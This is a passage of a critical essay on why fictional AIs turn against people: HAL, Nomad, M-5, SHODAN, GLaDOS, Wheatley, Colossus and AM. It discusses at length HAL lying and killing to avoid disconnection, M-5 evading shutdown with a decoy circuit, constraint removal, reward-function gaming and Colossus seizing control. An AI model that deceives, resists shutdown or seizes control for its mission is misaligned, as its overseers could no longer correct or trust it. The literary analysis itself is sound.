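Bowman has a kinder theory about Poole's death. He accepts that unconscious guilt made HAL attack the link with Earth, but he likes to think that HAL meant only to destroy the unit that would prove HAL had lied, not to kill Poole. In his theory, HAL then panicked, as Bowman once had when he nearly drowned. The theory is generous, because Poole was holding the unit when the half-ton pod came at him under full thrust.

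### Kubrick's nervous breakdown

Kubrick told Gelmis that HAL went through "an acute emotional crisis" because he could not accept signs that he could be wrong. He said most advanced computer theorists thought a machine that was cleverer than people and could learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love and envy. Kubrick said such a machine could have a nervous breakdown, as HAL did, but he did not mention the secret.

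This explanation fits the middle of the film better than Clarke's does. HAL boasts to the BBC about his record, and when his twin contradicts him, he blames human error. Putting the unit back would have settled whether HAL was wrong, and he kills Poole just as Poole is about to do it. HAL admits to "some very poor decisions" only when Bowman is taking him apart, and by then he seems more afraid than concerned about his record.

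However, HAL suggested the test himself, which would be strange if he already feared the result. Perhaps he was still sincerely confident and became afraid only when the twin disagreed. Kubrick's account also doesn't explain the first mistake, because HAL could hardly have been upset by evidence of his fallibility before there was any. The mistake might have been an ordinary slip, but then it was a coincidence that it came immediately after a conversation about secrets. The deaths of the sleepers are also hard to explain, since they had seen nothing.

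Kubrick's explanation of where HAL's motive comes from is hard to classify. If HAL developed feelings by learning from experience, his pride would be learned behaviour. Bowman's answer to the BBC suggests that HAL's pride is imitated, since programmers gave him a human manner, and a machine that copies people's friendliness might also copy their touchiness. Or the pride may come from HAL's design, because everyone who built him seems to have told him that he could not be wrong. Kubrick probably didn't need to choose between these explanations. He wanted audiences to imagine sharing the planet with machines that had as much emotional potential as people.

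Mind Matters (2026) favors a reading in which HAL has little feeling. Its essayist can imagine a robot ranking its orders and putting Mission Control's above its earlier programming, but not a toaster forming a conscience. The essay attributes this reading to Kubrick, although it differs greatly from what he told Gelmis. Ranking the orders could explain why HAL puts the mission before the crew. It explains the AE-35 report poorly, because a computer that had settled which order came first would have kept the secret without difficulty and gone on predicting faults correctly.

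### Who told HAL to lie

In the sequel, which Clarke published as a novel in 1982 and Peter Hyams filmed in 1984, a joint American and Soviet crew reaches the abandoned Discovery. Dr Chandra, who designed HAL, goes through the computer's memory and finds the orders to hide the monolith. In the film, he says the orders contradicted the basic purpose of HAL's design, which was to process information without distorting or concealing it. HAL could not function and became paranoid. Chandra blames "people who find it easy to lie", and the orders turn out to have come from the National Security Council.

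The sequel explains HAL's breakdown in the same way as Clarke's 1968 novel, but focuses much more on who was to blame. In the novel, Clarke treated the planners' reasons as at least arguable. A secret study had found that people who believed they had met aliens could become violent, though Bowman suspects that the governments involved also wanted to make contact first. In the 1984 film, the officials are just habitual liars. Floyd insists that he never authorised anyone to tell HAL about the monolith. This doesn't fit the earlier film, where Floyd says in a recording that HAL knew.

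The end of the 1984 film is a rough test of why HAL killed. The crew have to leave in a hurry and need HAL to fire Discovery's engines, which will leave him behind to be destroyed. They would rather not tell him, but when he questions the plan, Chandra tells him the truth. HAL thanks him and carries on with the launch. This is hard to reconcile with a HAL who will kill to stay switched on, and it supports Chandra's view that the lying caused HAL's breakdown. It doesn't quite rule out the fear of disconnection in Clarke's first novel, since HAL has already been disconnected and woken up again, but this time he cooperates even though he won't wake up.

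### Self-defence and the mission

HAL gives his own reasons when he refuses to open the doors. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," he tells Bowman. He then says he knows that the two men were planning to disconnect him, and that he can't allow it. This is the closest the film comes to a confession, and it fits the order of events, since HAL harms nobody until he has read their lips. *Hal's Ready for His Close-up*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the lip-reading scene as a close-up of a character in crisis who realises that his crewmates are about to betray him.

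The two reasons could be the same. If HAL thinks he is the best judge of the mission, he has to stay connected to protect it, much as Asimov's Machines preserve themselves for humanity's sake. His motive would then come from his design, and he wouldn't need feelings. This also explains why he kills the sleepers, whom Bowman could have woken to help him.

That explanation doesn't account for the false report, which HAL makes before anybody has threatened him. Some viewers suppose that he invented the fault to cut the ship off from Earth and take control. The film doesn't rule this out, but it would mean that he was scheming from early in the voyage, and it doesn't explain why. He may also be lying at the pod bay door, or leaving something out, since by then he has good reason to present his actions as duty.

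### Dennett for the defence

In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), a chapter in a book about HAL and real computing, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered whether HAL could be guilty of murder. The MIT Press Reader republished the chapter in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which means having the relevant purposes and beliefs. It doesn't require emotion, so a killer who feels nothing is just as guilty.

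Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, had purposes and beliefs of a sort. Dennett credits the computer with the win, not its programmers, but he doesn't think it could be morally responsible for anything. For that, it would also need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it could notice and criticise its habits of thought. HAL seems to have these, since he tells Bowman that he can't rid himself of a suspicion about the mission and finds certain stories hard to put out of his mind.

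That example is weaker than it looks, because HAL knew the truth and was at least partly feigning suspicion. But pretending to have a nagging thought takes a complicated mind, and Dennett says such a mind can deceive itself and others.

Dennett decides that HAL could be guilty, then considers the usual excuses. HAL might be insane. He may have states that act like emotions by fixing his attention and setting his priorities, and a blown fuse or the strain of the mission could make these break down. He might also be the victim of something like brainwashing, if his training left him unable to respond to reasons. The only sign of this is that he made a mistake, which 9000s supposedly never do. Dennett calls the claim that they can't the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL's name stands for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and heuristic programs save time by taking shortcuts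 that will sometimes be wrong. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1946, when he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. If Dennett is right, HAL's first mistake needs no special cause, which considerably strengthens Kubrick's explanation.

The last excuse Dennett considers for HAL is duress, which includes self-defence. He argues that Bowman's plan to remove HAL's memory units was assault rather than murder, because the units could be put back, although HAL would be in a coma for an indefinite time. If HAL did not know that he could recover, his ignorance might excuse him, and his trainers would share the blame for not telling him. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without him. Dennett ends by asking, without answering, what he himself would do if he thought his mission more important than anything else.

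Dennett's defence of HAL is reasonable for the attack on Bowman and perhaps for the one on Poole, but it does little to excuse killing the three men who were asleep and had threatened nobody. A human who believed two colleagues were a danger to him would have trouble persuading a jury that he had to kill three others while they slept. HAL also never tried a milder response first, such as telling Bowman and Poole what he had overheard and asking them not to disconnect him. Dennett takes HAL's private thoughts from the novel and much of his dialogue from the film, and the HAL of the film may not have had those thoughts.

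### Amoral or misunderstood

Two essays from 2026 argue that HAL isn't evil. In Reactor's *HAL Is Not an Evil Robot*, K. J. Khan calls him amoral. She thinks he has only a "reward function", a measure of success that he tries to maximise, and that it requires him to complete the mission at all costs. Lying to the crew goes against his programming, and he no longer has to lie if they are dead. She compares him with a program that OpenAI researchers trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to crash repeatedly because that scored more points than finishing the race.

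A reader, Christopher L. Bennett, objected that Clarke's chapter is full of moral words such as guilt, integrity and conscience. He argued that an amoral computer would lie easily, and that HAL broke down because he took both honesty and obedience so seriously. Khan replied that HAL does have some morality but can't extend it beyond what his programmers gave him, which is why he suffers over a lie but has no qualms about killing. This is better than her first version, because HAL would have no conflict if completing the mission were all that mattered to him. He seems to have a very narrow conscience that includes honesty.

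Alejandro Rojas makes a similar case in *Forget Skynet* (2026), an article for Den of Geek. He treats HAL as an example of misalignment, researchers' term for AI behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. Misalignment often starts with an incomplete instruction, but Rojas observes that HAL's instructions were clear and conflicted with each other. He says HAL kills the astronauts because they have become obstacles, not because he hates them. HAL's voice in the film fits this reading, since he never raises it.

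The article's summary also warns of AI that "doesn't understand us", which is a less convincing description of HAL. He understands Bowman and Poole well enough to discover their plans by reading their lips. In Clarke's novel, it is mostly HAL's builders who fail to understand, because they didn't foresee how keeping a secret would affect a mind like his. HAL's own main misunderstanding is about himself, since he apparently doesn't know that a computer can be switched off and on again.

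## Damage, copied minds and removed restraints: Nomad, M-5, SHODAN and GLaDOS

Nobody damages or tampers with HAL's mind before he starts killing, so viewers have to look for the cause in his orders. Other stories show a more visible cause. In two episodes of the 1960s television series *Star Trek*, a collision alters one machine and an inventor copies his own mind into another. In the *System Shock* and *Portal* games, somebody removes the part that made a computer behave.

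These explanations look simpler than any of those given for HAL because the change happens at a definite moment. But a broken or missing part only explains why a machine stopped doing what it used to do, so the writer still has to explain its new behavior.

### A collision and a new mission

In "The Changeling" (1967), the Enterprise arrives at a group of inhabited planets and finds all four billion people dead. Nomad, a hovering cylinder about a metre long, killed them. It tells the captain, James Kirk, that its function is to look for "biological infestations" and destroy whatever is not perfect.

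According to Memory Alpha, a *Star Trek* encyclopedia, Earth launched the probe Nomad in 2002 to look for new life, and a meteoroid hit it three years later. Its designer, Jackson Roykirk, had wanted to build a perfect thinking machine. Spock, the ship's science officer, joins his mind to Nomad's and pieces together the rest from its damaged memory. Nomad drifted until it met Tan Ru, an alien probe that collected soil samples and sterilised them. The two machines repaired each other and became one. Their missions merged too, so the new machine looks for life and sterilises it unless it is perfect.

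This plot works only if the accident changes Nomad's goal and leaves its abilities alone. Nomad reads the ship's language files faster than the terminal can supply them. It kills the chief engineer, Scott, then studies tapes on human anatomy and brings him back to life. It also makes the engines run faster than anyone thought possible. Its one serious mistake is confusing Kirk with its maker, Roykirk. It spares the ship because it thinks its creator is aboard, which Reactor's *The Changeling*, a review of the episode, calls "an amazing, and lucky coincidence".

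Damage rarely gives a machine a new purpose, because very few of the many ways it can fail would produce one. If a meteor hit a lawnmower, the owner would expect it to stop working, not to start pruning roses.

The episode explains Nomad's purpose fairly well, because that purpose doesn't come from the meteor damage. After the impact, Nomad wandered, as one would expect of a damaged probe. The instruction to sterilise came from Tan Ru, where it had been working properly. The repair then combined two harmless instructions into a deadly one.

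The episode doesn't explain why Nomad demands perfection. Neither probe's mission, as Spock describes it, had anything to do with perfection, and sterilising soil doesn't normally involve checking which microbes to kill. Perhaps Nomad absorbed Roykirk's ambition to build a perfect machine and took itself as the standard. The episode also makes Tan Ru very powerful without saying why a soil collector would need to be, and TrekCore, a fan site, asks how two survey probes came to have weapons that can destroy whole planets.

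Kirk defeats Nomad by first getting it to agree that it must sterilise everything that is in error, without exception. He then tells it that it mistook him for Roykirk, failed to notice the mistake, and has not sterilised itself. Nomad accepts this and blows up just after the crew beam it into space. The trick depends on Nomad still being able to reason after the collision, since a machine with scrambled logic might have ignored the contradiction. Torie Atkinson, one of Reactor's two reviewers, asks why Nomad doesn't decide that Kirk, being imperfect, must be the one in error. It had good reason to, because it had just read his medical files.

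The probe that Roykirk launched would not have killed anyone, so Nomad's motives changed more clearly than HAL's or Speedy's did. But perhaps the original Nomad ceased to exist. Kirk calls the machine he meets a changeling, after the fairy child in folklore that takes the place of a human baby. The other reviewer, Eugene Myers, thinks the analogy doesn't quite fit, but it fits well if the repair produced a new machine with the old one's name, rather than making a gentle machine cruel.

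It is hard to blame anyone for Nomad, since Roykirk could hardly have planned for Tan Ru. The essay *Star Trek (1966-69)*, however, treats computers in the original series as machines that do what people program them to do, so any antisocial behaviour is their makers' fault. Its own example is a computer from later in the same season, whose maker is much more plainly at fault.

### Daystrom's copy of himself

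In "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), Dr Richard Daystrom installs his new computer, the M-5, on the Enterprise. He hopes to show that it can run the ship with a crew of only twenty. It does very well at first. When it chooses people to explore a planet, it leaves out Kirk and the ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, as "non-essential personnel". It then wins a mock battle against two other starships.

Soon afterwards, M-5 destroys an unmanned freighter that poses no threat. When Kirk tries to switch it off, it surrounds itself with a force field, and the beam it uses to connect itself to the engines kills a crewman, Harper. Spock and Scott spend a long time disconnecting it from the ship's steering, then find that it has moved its controls elsewhere and left the old circuit running as a decoy. In a second exercise, it attacks four starships with full-strength weapons and kills everyone aboard one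 of them, the Excalibur.

Spock says this is not logical behaviour for a computer. Daystrom explains that he has imprinted human "engrams", meaning patterns of memory and thought, on M-5's circuits. He later admits the engrams are his own, and Spock concludes that M-5's drive to preserve itself probably comes from them.

M-5 behaves much like Daystrom. He won a Nobel Prize when he was very young, and McCoy thinks he has been trying ever since to prove he deserved it. The first four M computers were failures. When Daystrom finally breaks down, he rages about colleagues who laughed at him behind his back and became famous by building on his work. He tells the computer, "You are great...I am great!" M-5 has the same high opinion of itself and calls itself "the ultimate achievement in computer evolution".

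Daystrom and M-5 also both see enemies where there are none. Daystrom takes any doubt about M-5 as an attack on him, and M-5 takes a military exercise as a war. They make similar excuses. Daystrom says that Harper's death was an accident because he "simply got in the way", and M-5 says that the ships attacked it. Daystrom wants computers to take over dangerous work so that people no longer have to die in space. M-5 likewise says that it must survive to protect people, though it has just killed hundreds of them.

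Imitation explains the style of M-5's conduct very well, but not its timing. The engrams were there from the start, yet M-5 fought the first mock battle without hurting anyone. It was already heading for the freighter when Kirk first tried to disengage it, so fear of being switched off can't explain why it set out to attack. According to Memory Alpha, M-5's instinct for self-preservation became dominant during the battle drills. Daystrom's fears had already given M-5 a reason to defend itself, and the first drill, a surprise attack by two friendly ships, would then have taught it that approaching ships are dangerous. Daystrom says something similar when he tells McCoy that M-5 is "growing, learning", although he is defending the machine.

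Daystrom tries to talk M-5 out of the attack and breaks down. Kirk then asks M-5 whether it has to survive by murder. It answers that it cannot murder, because "Murder is contrary to the laws of man and God." Kirk tells it to scan the Excalibur. M-5 finds nobody alive, agrees that the penalty for murder is death, and switches off the Enterprise's shields so that the other starships can destroy it.

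M-5 recognizes the laws of God, though a computer for running starships has no obvious need for them. TrekCore's synopsis says that M-5 repents because Daystrom would have abhorred what it did. He had copied his conscience into it along with his ambition, which is why an appeal to its guilt works. Nomad, by contrast, destroyed itself without remorse because its rule required it to. An appeal to guilt over killing would not have worked on the HAL of Clarke's novel either, who felt guilty only about lying.

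M-5 had this conscience while it was firing, but the conscience didn't stop it because M-5 didn't think of the attack as murder until Kirk made it look at a ship full of dead people. Daystrom likewise managed to think of Harper's death as something that just happened. M-5's repentance is also rather careless, because it leaves the Enterprise unshielded with a crew still aboard. They survive only because Bob Wesley, the commander of the other ships, decides not to fire. Reactor's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) asks why nobody tried talking to M-5 before it attacked the starships, which the episode never explains.

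The stolen brain in the 1931 *Frankenstein* was supposed to bring only a criminal's violence. Daystrom's engrams are a better explanation, since a copied mind would presumably bring its virtues as well as its vices. Spock extends the idea when he says that a computer with McCoy's engrams would produce a "torrential flood of illogic". On this theory, the machine's safety depends on whose mind is copied, and Daystrom's was a poor choice.

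Green (2006), reviewing the episode in *The Ultimate Computer*, complains that Daystrom's madness lets the writers avoid asking what would happen if the computer worked. Laurence Wolfe, a mathematician, wrote the original story mainly about Daystrom and M-5, and D. C. Fontana rewrote it around Kirk's fear that a machine would take his job. Green's complaint is fair, because M-5 might have done that job well if a calmer inventor had supplied the engrams, and Kirk would then have needed a different reason to object to it.

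### SHODAN re-examines her priorities

*System Shock* (1994) is a game set in 2072 on Citadel Station, a space station run by an artificial intelligence called SHODAN. Security guards arrest an unnamed hacker for breaking into the files of the company that owns the station. Edward Diego, a corrupt executive, offers to drop the charges and provide an expensive brain implant if the hacker secretly removes SHODAN's ethical constraints. Diego wants to steal an experimental virus and sell it as a weapon. The hacker removes the constraints, receives the implant and spends six months in a healing coma.

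By the time the hacker wakes up, SHODAN has killed most of the crew or turned them into mutants and cyborgs. She plans to fire the station's mining laser at Earth. After the hacker stops that, she tries to release the virus on Earth, and then to copy herself into its computer networks. She has also come to think of herself as a god and says the title suits her. The 2023 remake tells much the same story.

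Čapek's Dr Gall caused trouble by adding something to his robots, whereas Diego only has something removed from SHODAN. The game's theory is that her goodness was a separate component and that everything else in her would work without it. This is plausible as engineering, since a mechanic can remove a car's brakes without touching the engine. But a parked car without brakes only rolls away if it is on a slope, so the missing restraint doesn't by itself explain why SHODAN does so much in six months.

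In the game's introduction, SHODAN briefly explains why she changed. The narrator tells the story of Diego and the hacker, stammers on reaching the removal of the constraints, and is revealed to be SHODAN herself. "I re-examine my priorities, and draw new conclusions," she says. This suggests that she could always weigh one goal against another, and that ethics had been one of the things she weighed. Without it, the same reasoning led her to different conclusions. She has not broken down, as HAL perhaps did.

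SHODAN may instead have wanted to rule all along and been held back by the constraints. Susan Calvin similarly believed that the First Law restrained a natural resentment of people in Asimov's robots. The game doesn't show enough of SHODAN before the change to settle the matter.

Neither version explains SHODAN's grandeur very well. We might expect a mind with no ethics to keep mining and maintaining the station, with less concern about who gets hurt. SHODAN wants worship, despises human bodies and plainly enjoys frightening the player. None of this follows from lacking a rule against harming people. These feelings make her a very good villain, but the game gives no reason for them, so the charge of anthropomorphism seems fair here.

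Diego made a related mistake when he expected SHODAN to stop being good but keep obeying him, since the hacker had given him control of her. She stopped obeying him too, and he ended up as one of her cyborg servants. Whatever made her respect people's lives apparently also made her respect their orders.

A later *Star Trek* series has a character who loses his ethics without trying to take over the ship. In the *Voyager* episode "Equinox" (1999), a renegade captain captures Voyager's doctor, a computer-generated hologram, and deletes his "ethical subroutines". The doctor then cheerfully starts extracting information from a colleague's brain, which will ruin her mind, because his new captain has asked for it. Once he has his ethics back, he is appalled that anyone could do this to him so easily. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, a journal article on ethical subroutines in *Star Trek*, argues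 that they may be vital to humanity's survival.

The doctor is a better test of the missing-part theory than SHODAN because he gains no new ambition. Without his ethics he is still skilled, sociable and helpful, and the evil purpose comes from the man giving the orders. He shows that losing its ethics can make a machine very dangerous, but a machine's wish to be a god must come from somewhere else.

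If SHODAN went wrong because a part was missing, the natural remedy would be to put it back, but the hacker destroys her instead. She survives in a fragment of the station and returns in *System Shock 2* (1999), where she helps a soldier fight creatures that she made and can no longer control. She then turns on the soldier. She can evidently cooperate without ethics while she needs help.

### GLaDOS and the morality core

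The puzzle game *Portal* (2007) ends with a joke about this idea. The player controls Chell, who has to get through a series of test rooms in an underground laboratory owned by a company called Aperture Science. GLaDOS, the computer in charge, directs her in a polite, flat voice and promises her cake. After the last test, GLaDOS tries to drop her into a fire. Chell escapes and reaches the room where GLaDOS hangs from the ceiling.

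A metal sphere falls off GLaDOS, who says she doesn't know what it is and advises Chell to leave it alone. The player throws it into an incinerator. GLaDOS's voice becomes deeper and warmer, and she laughs. She has worked out that the sphere was a "morality core", which the scientists installed after she flooded the building with deadly nerve gas, to make her stop. She then turns the gas back on.

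GLaDOS's story resembles SHODAN's, but the events happen in a different order. SHODAN worked safely, as far as anyone knew, until the hacker removed her constraints. GLaDOS was killing people before she had a morality core, so losing it returns her to an earlier state. She does not fall from impartiality in *Portal*, though her manners at the start may suggest that she does. The scene where she loses the core doesn't explain why she wanted to gas the scientists.

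The core did not work well as a conscience either. While it was attached, GLaDOS lied constantly, sent Chell through a live-fire course designed for military androids, and tried to burn her alive. It seems to have prevented only the use of nerve gas. The engineers had guarded against a repeat of the last disaster, as is fairly common in safety work.

Three more spheres come off GLaDOS during the fight. One asks questions about everything it sees, one recites a revolting cake recipe, and one just snarls. Aperture's engineers evidently thought curiosity and anger were separate components too. In *Portal 2* (2011), she comes back without any of the spheres and is as curious and angry as before. She also has more reason to be angry, because she has spent the years since the fight reliving her own death.

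### Caroline in the computer

*Portal 2* gives GLaDOS a human past. Partway through the game, Chell falls into an abandoned part of the laboratory and hears old recordings of Aperture's founder, Cave Johnson, and his assistant, Caroline, who answers him brightly. In the last recording, Johnson is dying and wants his engineers to put his mind into a computer. If he dies before they manage it, Caroline is to run the company. He warns them that she will say she can't, and tells them to make her do it and to put her in the computer if they have to.

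At this point GLaDOS is running on a potato battery that Chell carries. When she hears the recordings, she finds herself answering Johnson in Caroline's words and is badly shaken. The game never shows what the engineers did, but it leaves little doubt that they made GLaDOS at least partly from Caroline.

M-5 talks like Daystrom and shares his grudges, but GLaDOS is much less like Caroline. Both are devoted to testing, and Johnson jokes that Caroline is married to science. GLaDOS's cruelty is closer to Johnson's. He happily tells volunteers about the horrible things his experiments may do to them, and when he rants about burning down people's houses with exploding lemons, GLaDOS cheers him on. She may have picked up the company's outlook as well as Caroline's mind.

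Another possibility is that GLaDOS is cruel because of what people did to Caroline. If the engineers forced her into the machine, as Johnson told them to, she had a strong motive for killing them. Her cruelty would then be learned, like that of Frankenstein's creature, who became violent after people mistreated him. The recordings support this explanation only indirectly, since Caroline never refuses in them and GLaDOS doesn't remember having been her.

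GLaDOS recovers a conscience. She tells Chell that scientists were always attaching cores to her to control her behaviour, so she has heard voices all her life. Now she hears the voice of a conscience, and it terrifies her because for the first time the voice is her own. A conscience that belongs to the mind itself should be much harder to lose than one attached from outside, as the morality core was.

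A few scenes later, the game undermines the idea that all of GLaDOS's decency comes from Caroline. GLaDOS saves Chell's life, says that the experience has taught her where Caroline lives in her brain, and deletes Caroline. If Caroline had been the only source of her decency, GLaDOS should then have killed Chell, but she lets her go. She says that killing Chell is too hard and that the easiest solution is usually the best, which is reasonable after so many failed attempts. She may also be hiding some affection, or the deletion may not have worked, since she sings over the closing credits that Caroline is still "in here too".

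### Wheatley takes over

The other machine in *Portal 2* is Wheatley, a chatty, nervous sphere who wakes Chell from a long sleep and helps her try to escape. He does this partly because he is in charge of thousands of sleeping test subjects, most of them probably dead, and is afraid of being blamed. He and Chell accidentally wake GLaDOS, then defeat her by transferring him into the laboratory's central computer in her place.

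Wheatley is delighted and calls a lift to take Chell to the surface. Then he starts laughing and wonders why they have to leave right now. When GLaDOS tells him that Chell did all the work, he turns on them both. He puts GLaDOS into a potato battery and accuses Chell of bossing him about. GLaDOS recognises him as a sphere that engineers once attached to her to make her stupid by feeding her bad ideas. He flies into a rage and, only a few minutes after taking power, knocks them both down a shaft.

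The game comes close to running an experiment, since it puts two minds in the same position and takes each of them out again.

| Mind | Position | Treatment of Chell |
|---|---|---|
| GLaDOS | In charge of the laboratory | Tests her and tries to kill her |
| Wheatley | A small sphere on a rail | Helps her escape |
| Wheatley | In charge | Keeps her prisoner, tests her and tries to kill her |
| GLaDOS | In a potato | Helps her stop Wheatley |
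| GLaDOS | Back in charge | Saves her life and releases her |
| Wheatley | Adrift in space | Wishes that he could apologise to her |

All but one of these cases support the idea that power corrupts. The exception is GLaDOS's second period in charge, when she has all her old power back and says she has deleted her conscience, but still sends Chell to the surface. So being in charge cannot be enough on its own to turn a mind into a killer. Her good behaviour in the potato is also weak evidence that power corrupts, because she needs Chell to carry her about.

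GLaDOS offers a physical explanation for Wheatley's behavior. The central computer produces euphoria whenever a test subject solves a test, but the effect weakens with repetition, so the mind inside wants more and more tests. She says the euphoria never bothered her because she was in it for the science. Her explanation accounts well for why Wheatley becomes obsessed with testing, why he soon finds his own tests unsatisfying, and why he neglects the reactor that is about to blow up. But he betrays Chell before he has run any tests, so he can't yet be addicted.

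A third explanation is that Wheatley had resented people for some time and had been mild only because he lacked the power to act on it. His complaint that Chell bossed him about refers to events from before he took over. He is also very sensitive about being called a moron, and since Aperture built him to be one, he must have heard it before. His final apology counts slightly against this explanation, because he seems sincerely ashamed when only another sphere can hear him, but he could be ashamed of something he had wanted to do.

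Wounded pride is probably the main cause of Wheatley's first betrayal, with power making it dangerous, and the euphoria is the main cause of his later obsession. He also does a lot of harm through incompetence. None of the three explanations accounts for his behaviour alone, and the game doesn't seem to favour one.

### The player's share of the blame

In these games, the player controls the character who makes the mistake, and sometimes the player makes it by pressing a button. The audience of a novel or film can only watch as Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature or Daystrom copies his own mind.

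In the original *System Shock*, the hacker removes SHODAN's constraints in the introduction, before the player can act, so the player inherits the guilt without having made the decision. Most of the blame belongs to Diego, who ordered the change for money. Some belongs to the hacker, who was facing prison but also wanted the implant, and some to the company, which gave control of a whole station to a mind whose ethics one person could delete. The player spends the rest of the game among the victims, listening to their recorded messages. At the end, the company offers the hacker a job, but the hacker declines and goes back to hacking.

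In *Portal*, the player has to incinerate GLaDOS's morality core. GLaDOS advises against it, but by then she has lied about almost everything, so her advice sounds like a reason to do it. She has also trained the player to do it. In an earlier test, she gives Chell, the player's character, a box painted with hearts, encourages her to think of it as a companion, and then makes her incinerate it, so the player will naturally try the same thing with the core.

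It would be harsh to call burning the core a crime, since Chell doesn't know what it does and she is the only person the gas can reach. The gas doesn't start until the core burns, so a suspicious player can hold it for as long as she likes, but the story won't continue until she throws it into the incinerator.

The player is more responsible in *Portal 2*, since she knows that she is giving Wheatley control of the whole laboratory. He has already proved foolish, though not yet cruel, and GLaDOS has been trying to kill her. When GLaDOS refuses to consent and the transfer stalls, an automatic voice asks for somebody to press a button to settle the dispute. GLaDOS does everything she can to keep Chell away from it. Most players press it gladly, and GLaDOS later reminds Chell who put him in charge. A player who has second thoughts cannot choose another ruler for the laboratory or leave it without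 one, and the two machines keep arguing until she presses the button.

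## War computers: Colossus, AM and Skynet

In three stories from the Cold War, governments put the computers Colossus, AM and Skynet in charge of their weapons, and each computer ends up ruling the human race or trying to wipe it out. Unlike the missile computer in *WarGames* (1983), these three can't be taught to do better. They start with much the same job but come to want different things. Colossus wants peace, AM wants revenge, and Skynet seems to want to survive.

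Unlike SHODAN, which the hacker altered, these machines go wrong without anyone tampering with them. Science Fiction Filmsite's *Colossus* puts the film among the many in which machines turn on their makers "without any sort of sabotage or intervention". The war computers' new behaviour must therefore come from the job they were given or from something that happens when they become self-aware.

### Colossus and the prevention of war

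D. F. Jones, a British navy veteran, published *Colossus* in 1966, and Joseph Sargent filmed it as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). In the film, Dr Charles Forbin seals a computer inside a mountain, and the President announces that it now controls America's nuclear weapons. In his speech, which Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) transcribes, the President promises that Colossus "has no emotions. Knows no fear, no hate. No envy." He adds that it can't act unless there is a threat.

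Within minutes, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, and soon demands a link to it. The two computers begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour and then produce new physics. When the alarmed governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The Americans reconnect in time for Colossus to shoot down the Soviet missile, but the Soviets reconnect too late, and the American missile destroys an oil complex and a nearby town.

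The computers merge and start giving orders. They have Forbin's Soviet counterpart killed, keep Forbin under constant watch, and have programmers shot for trying to overload the system. When technicians secretly begin disarming the missiles, Colossus pretends not to notice. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it says in its first broadcast to the world. "This object is attained." During the same broadcast, it sets off two warheads in their silos.

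This explanation is based on design, and it is coherent. A computer with one side's missiles can only deter the other side, while a computer with both sides' missiles can stop either from attacking. It can be sure of keeping them only if nobody is able to take them away, so it has to watch people and punish them. Colossus gains authority at every step, but nothing has corrupted it, because it has had the same purpose since its first day. The President was right that it had no hatred, but wrong to think this made it safe.

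One weak point is how Colossus came to act on its own initiative. According to Hachette Australia, which published a recent edition of the novel, Forbin is worried when Colossus asks to talk to Guardian, because the computer he built shouldn't be able to ask for anything. Colossus's purpose explains why it wants to talk to Guardian, but not how it became able to want that. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* says that Colossus "gains consciousness" before it tries to take over, which makes even this story sound like one about a machine becoming conscious.

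The other weak point is that Colossus promises much more than peace. It says it will end famine, overpopulation and disease, and will extend itself into new machines devoted to truth and knowledge. Well-fed people may be less likely to fight, but the pursuit of knowledge is hardly necessary for preventing war. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* says that the computer "develops ambitions of its own" and calls it "emotionless, arrogant and practically omnipotent". It is hard to be both emotionless and arrogant, though a machine that was certain of its calculations might sound arrogant to the people it commanded.

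Colossus has no off switch because its designers, working on a defence programme, locked everyone out to keep the Soviets from getting in. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (Pynadath, 2007), a comic guide for would-be evil computers, contrasts it with HAL, which came from a space programme and which an astronaut could disconnect. Pynadath advises evil computers to look for funders "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself". The inventor of Williamson's humanoids made the same mistake of fearing people more than the technology when he put the humanoids' benevolent control beyond human reach.

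Colossus's arithmetic is open to question. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* estimates that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people throughout history. A machine that thinks in numbers would consider it well worth killing a million people to prevent another billion deaths. But the same essay points out that humanity got through the Cold War without such a ruler, and credits Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

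In the film, Colossus predicts that people will come to love it, and Forbin answers "Never!" In the novel his last word is "Never?", and Jones apparently meant the doubt seriously. EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* describes Colossus as humanity's guardian by the end of Jones's two sequels.

### AM's hatred

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the Cold War turns into a world war too complicated for people to manage. China, Russia and the United States each build an underground computer called AM to run the war. Gorrister, one of the last five people alive, tells the rest as a sort of bedtime story: "But one day AM woke up and knew who he was." AM joined the machines into one, killed everybody except the five, and has kept them alive for more than a century to torture them.

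In a speech quoted by Scientific American, AM says that it has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that engraving the word "hate" on every tiny fraction of them would not come close to expressing what it feels. AM doesn't say why, but the narrator, Ted, does in a passage reproduced by the study guide LitCharts: "We had given AM sentience. Inadvertently, of course, but sentience nonetheless." He adds that "AM could not wander, AM could not wonder, AM could not belong." People had made a mind that could think creatively and then given it nothing to do except fight a war.

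Ellison gave a similar account. An article on *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* quotes him as saying that AM has great powers but is trapped, "like the unloved child of a family that doesn't pay it any attention". Encyclopedia.com's entry on the story suggests that it can be read as being about "the destructive power of thwarted creativity".

The comparison with an unloved child recalls Frankenstein's creature, but the creature wanted company before anyone refused it. Ellison doesn't explain why AM would want to wander or belong. Having an ability doesn't by itself create a wish to use it, or resentment when it goes unused. AM is also less confined than Ted claims, since it can produce hurricanes and a giant bird. Colossus and Guardian, which had the same job as AM and no more freedom to move, took up physics.

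Ted has a second explanation, which contradicts the first. He says that AM took revenge out of the "innate loathing that all machines had always held" for their makers. If the loathing was innate, AM didn't need a grievance, and if all machines held it, even the simplest ones did. AM's own words fit the first explanation better, because it speaks of "how much I've come to hate you since I began to live". Ted is also an unreliable witness, since he is sure that AM has damaged the minds of the other four and left his alone.

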